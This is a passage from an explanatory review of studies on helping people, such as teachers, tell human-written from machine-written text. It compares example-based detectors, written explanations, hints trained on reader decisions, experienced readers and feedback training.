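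With only two possible authors, knowing whether a verdict is right means knowing who wrote the text. But 61.5% is a poor guide to how well people would do with ExaGPT in practice, where far fewer than half of its verdicts would be wrong. On ChatGPT texts it was right about 93% of the time. If readers judged right and wrong verdicts equally well, and overruled the detector whenever its evidence looked weak, they would identify the correct author only about 62% of the time, much less often than if they accepted every verdict.

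ExaGPT also depends on the right collection of texts. With a collection of Wikipedia texts, it was barely better than guessing on how-to guides by GPT-4. A teacher would need past answers to similar questions, plus machine-written ones for comparison. Five hundred of each might be enough, since cutting the collection to that size hardly affected ExaGPT's performance.

### Reasons in words

*Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, May 2026) introduced TELL, a detector that marks passages and explains next to each one why it suggests a human or a machine author. TELL also gives an overall verdict. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, it caught 63.8% of machine texts. In a text about computer networks, it pointed out that a sentence describes two servers "with one acting as both the server and the other as the client", a contradiction that a reader can confirm by rereading the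 sentence. LIME might highlight "server" without explaining why.

Creo and Ranganath report that TELL's explanations won 72.3% of comparisons with comments by experienced human readers. Five language models judged these comparisons on 200 articles, and TELL's win rate ranged from 66% to 78% depending on the model. The models assessed whether the explanations were concrete, falsifiable, coherent, plausible and grounded in the text. A well-written explanation could score well on all five criteria and still name the wrong author.

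No people took part in this test, which Creo and Ranganath attribute to their budget, so the test did not measure whether TELL improves readers' decisions. The judges may also have favoured TELL for reasons that wouldn't matter to a teacher. Its comments were about a quarter longer than the human ones, and one of the judges was the model that TELL was built from, though leaving that judge out changes the average by less than half a point.

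Creo and Ranganath argue that reasons built into a detector are better than SHAP scores calculated afterwards, which can easily be unfaithful. But during training they sometimes told the model who had written a text, and it learned to write reasons that fitted the answer. A model trained like this may well give good reasons for a verdict it reached on other grounds.

People seem to like written reasons. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 online shoppers saw six product reviews, some of them fake. Each review came with word highlights, made with LRP rather than LIME, and a plain-language explanation by ChatGPT. Participants rated the written explanations better than the highlights for understanding, satisfaction, trust and help with the decision.

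This study tested participants' opinions. The task was easy for ChatGPT, which had classified all six reviews correctly, so participants never saw a persuasive explanation for a wrong verdict. The researchers also based the explanations on the signs that ten interviewees said they looked for in fake reviews. Explanations based on these signs are easy to accept, but they could also reinforce readers' mistakes, because untrained readers are often wrong about what machine writing looks like.

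### Hints trained on people's decisions

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Shu, Guo and colleagues tried to train explanations based on whether they help readers reach the right answer. The explanations are short hints that begin with "Look for" and do not state a verdict.

The texts were Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-5.4 summarised each post, then wrote a new one of about the same length from the summary. Its instructions were to sound like someone talking to a friend and to avoid familiar giveaways, such as too many dashes and lists of three.

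Three leading language models first wrote hints for some of these texts, and 2,452 volunteers used them to make 21,263 judgements. Only 51.3% were correct. The researchers then trained a small network, the simulator, to predict from a text and its hints how likely a person was to answer "AI". Finally, they had another language model, Qwen 3.6, write eight sets of hints for each of a new batch of texts, and trained it to produce more of the kind that earned a high reward:

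r = log S(correct answer | text, hints)

Here S is the simulator's estimate of the probability that a reader answers correctly. Because of the logarithm, raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.2 earns almost four times as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. Training therefore works hardest against hints that would mislead nearly everyone. (The full reward also includes small penalties for long hints and for straying too far from the original model.)

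In the main experiment, 1,277 volunteers made 14,789 judgements about 678 other texts, half of them by GPT-5.4. Each volunteer saw one kind of hint or none. The percentages in the table are estimates that allow for differences between volunteers and between texts.

| Hints | Correct on human texts | Correct on machine texts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 45.4% | 50.2% |
| From untrained Qwen | 59.9% | 42.4% | 51.2% |
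| From untrained Qwen, given examples of good and bad hints | 63.3% | 42.6% | 53.1% |
| Trained on which hints people preferred | 62.9% | 44.9% | 54.0% |
| Trained on Qwen's own accuracy as a detector | 61.1% | 48.2% | 54.7% |
| Trained on decisions by a language model posing as a reader | 61.9% | 48.3% | 55.2% |
| Trained on people's decisions | 66.7% | 60.8% | 63.8% |

Hints trained on people's decisions beat the best alternative by more than eight points. The other hints mostly helped people recognise human texts, and none brought them above 50% on machine texts. Shu and colleagues found that these other hints tended to suggest a human author regardless of who had written the text. Their example is a machine-written post whose author is "pumped but pretty nervous too". One hint might describe this as informal emotional language, which suggests a person, while another might describe the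 same words as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests a machine.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to sort hints by the author they seemed to imply. People judged machine texts correctly 65.3% of the time when the hint implied machine authorship, but only 37.3% of the time when it implied a human author. Some of this gap may come from the texts themselves, since an obviously artificial post is more likely to get a hint about artificial style.

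Still, the two figures nearly explain the main result. After the model was trained on people's decisions, 81.4% of the hints for machine texts implied a machine. If people were right 65.3% of the time with those hints and 37.3% with the rest, they would be right 60.1% of the time overall, close to the 60.8% found in the experiment. The hints may therefore work mainly by implying the model's answer, and readers may not have learned much about machine writing.

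If so, readers might judge more accurately with a plain verdict than with hints. The version of Qwen that the researchers trained as a detector was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 63.8% for people given the best hints. Shu and colleagues left verdicts out because people tend to drift towards a stated answer, but a hint that suggests the wrong answer can apparently mislead them in the same way.

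People's preferences were a poor measure of usefulness, as they were for LIME in Vienna. The researchers collected 18,891 comparisons of hints and trained a model on them. People preferred this model's hints to those of the leading models 62.2% of the time, but readers who used its hints were right only 54.0% of the time.

The website did not run all the conditions at the same time, so the groups may have differed in ways that random assignment couldn't even out. But the method's lead over the best alternative is based on more than 3,700 judgements for each. The method also worked on another task, where its hints raised people's accuracy at guessing the party of a speaker in the US Congress to 61.7%, compared with 50.7% without hints.

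### Readers who know the style

Some people need little help to recognise machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) first gave five people 60 nonfiction articles, half of them by GPT-4o. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 56.7% of the machine articles but also about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing, although their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The fifth, who edited machine-written text every day, was almost perfect.

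The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, and all of them did well. On average, the five experts caught 92.7% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human-written ones. They judged 240 more articles, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro and some that the researchers had altered to evade detection. Nobody told them which of their answers were right. The majority vote of the five was wrong on one article out of 300.

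That vote wrongly flagged none of the 150 human-written articles, although with a sample of that size the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as about 2%. Individual experts were less reliable. One caught every Claude article but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, and none of o1-pro's disguised ones, because this reader too readily took informality as a sign of human writing. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude round. A school would usually have only one teacher read an answer. At the study's rate of $2 per reading, five readings cost $10 per article.

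The experts looked for words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that journalists repeatedly write "says", while chatbots use "notes" or "explains". The inexperienced readers suspected any unusual word and any neutral tone, and they expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than machines. A LIME highlight on "crucial" might therefore confirm what an expert already knows, while a novice might take it as a warning about long words in general. Russell and colleagues did not test highlights, so this is a guess.

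The study does not show that heavy use of ChatGPT makes someone an expert, because the researchers found one excellent reader and then looked for others like that reader. The group was also small, with only five people. The articles in the study could be nearly 1,000 words long, so readers could notice structural habits that may not appear in a 100-word answer.

### Practice with the right answers

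If experience helps, readers might gain some of it faster through practice. For *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) asked 254 native Czech speakers to pick the human-written text in each of 17 pairs. Each text was about 100 words long, and both texts in a pair continued the same passage, one written by the passage's author and the other by GPT-4o. About half of the participants, chosen at random, learned the right answer after each pair, while the others saw their results only at the end.

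The preprint *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports that people given immediate feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those without it. Only the feedback group improved during the experiment, with the odds of a correct answer rising by about 5% per trial. By a rough calculation, this means an increase from about 53% correct at the start to about 75% at the end, although the results from trial to trial were erratic.

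Feedback seems to have worked partly by correcting false beliefs. Participants found the machine text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume that a human had written the more readable text. This tendency was weaker in the feedback group. Participants without feedback also relied more on the idea that machines write in a static, formal way.

Feedback also changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. This may matter to a teacher as much as accuracy itself, because a teacher who is certain and wrong is the most likely to accuse a student. Both groups were about equally confident on average. But without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they were most confident, and were then right less than half the time. With feedback, high confidence usually went with a correct answer.

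Milička and colleagues found no link between how often people used language models and how well they recognised machine-written text. This seems to contradict Russell and colleagues, but the two studies measured different kinds of use. The Czech participants reported how often they used the models for any purpose, while the American experts regularly wrote or edited with them. Frequent use for other tasks, such as finding recipes, probably teaches people little about how the models write.

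Not all training works. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, asked people to judge whether a person or an AI had written advice about diabetes or back pain. Neither training with annotated examples nor personal experience of the condition made a difference. Milička and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which immediate feedback did not help. Volunteers in the first stage of Shu and colleagues' project saw the right answer after each judgement but averaged only 51.3% accuracy. They completed fewer than nine judgements each on average, and many of their hints were misleading, which may have outweighed whatever they learned.

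A school could try such practice cheaply by mixing student answers from before ChatGPT's release with a chatbot's answers to the same questions, and telling teachers after each guess whether a student or the chatbot wrote the answer. Teachers would probably need to repeat the practice as chatbots change, because the Czech experiment used one model and didn't test whether the skill carried over to another.

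### Why these results can't be ranked against LIME

| Aid | What people judged | Texts | Accuracy without the aid | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExaGPT's similar passages | Whether a verdict was right | Articles, guides and posts by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Dolly-v2 | 50% (accepting every verdict) | 61.5% |
| Hints trained on decisions | Who wrote a post | 50–250 words, GPT-5.4 | 50.2% | 63.8% |
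| Writing experience with language models | Who wrote an article | Under 1,000 words, GPT-4o | About 52% | About 95% |
| Immediate feedback | Which of two texts was human | About 100 words, GPT-4o, in Czech | 55.4% | 65.1% |

This table has no figure for the Vienna experiment because its participants predicted a detector's verdicts. Their predictions got worse after they saw LIME.

The table's figures for feedback and trained hints are not directly comparable. Readers given feedback chose between two texts, while readers given hints judged one text at a time, which is harder. Under signal detection theory, a standard model from psychology, 65.1% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single texts, slightly below the result for hints. The single-text figure is more relevant to a reviewer who has only one suspicious answer to judge.

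The texts also differ. ChatGPT wrote the Vienna answers in its first weeks, without instructions to hide its style. GPT-5.4 had explicit instructions to hide its style, and people without hints could not tell its posts from human ones. An aid that adds 14 points on those posts might add more on ordinary chatbot answers, which contain more signs of machine writing, or less if readers already notice most of those signs.

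The SHAP result in Koike and colleagues' test is the closest to a direct comparison, since SHAP also highlights words. People who saw SHAP's highlights could not tell right verdicts from wrong ones, although the odd cutoff may have made their task harder. In the Vienna study, SHAP's explanations were generally more faithful than LIME's, so there is little reason to expect LIME would have done better.
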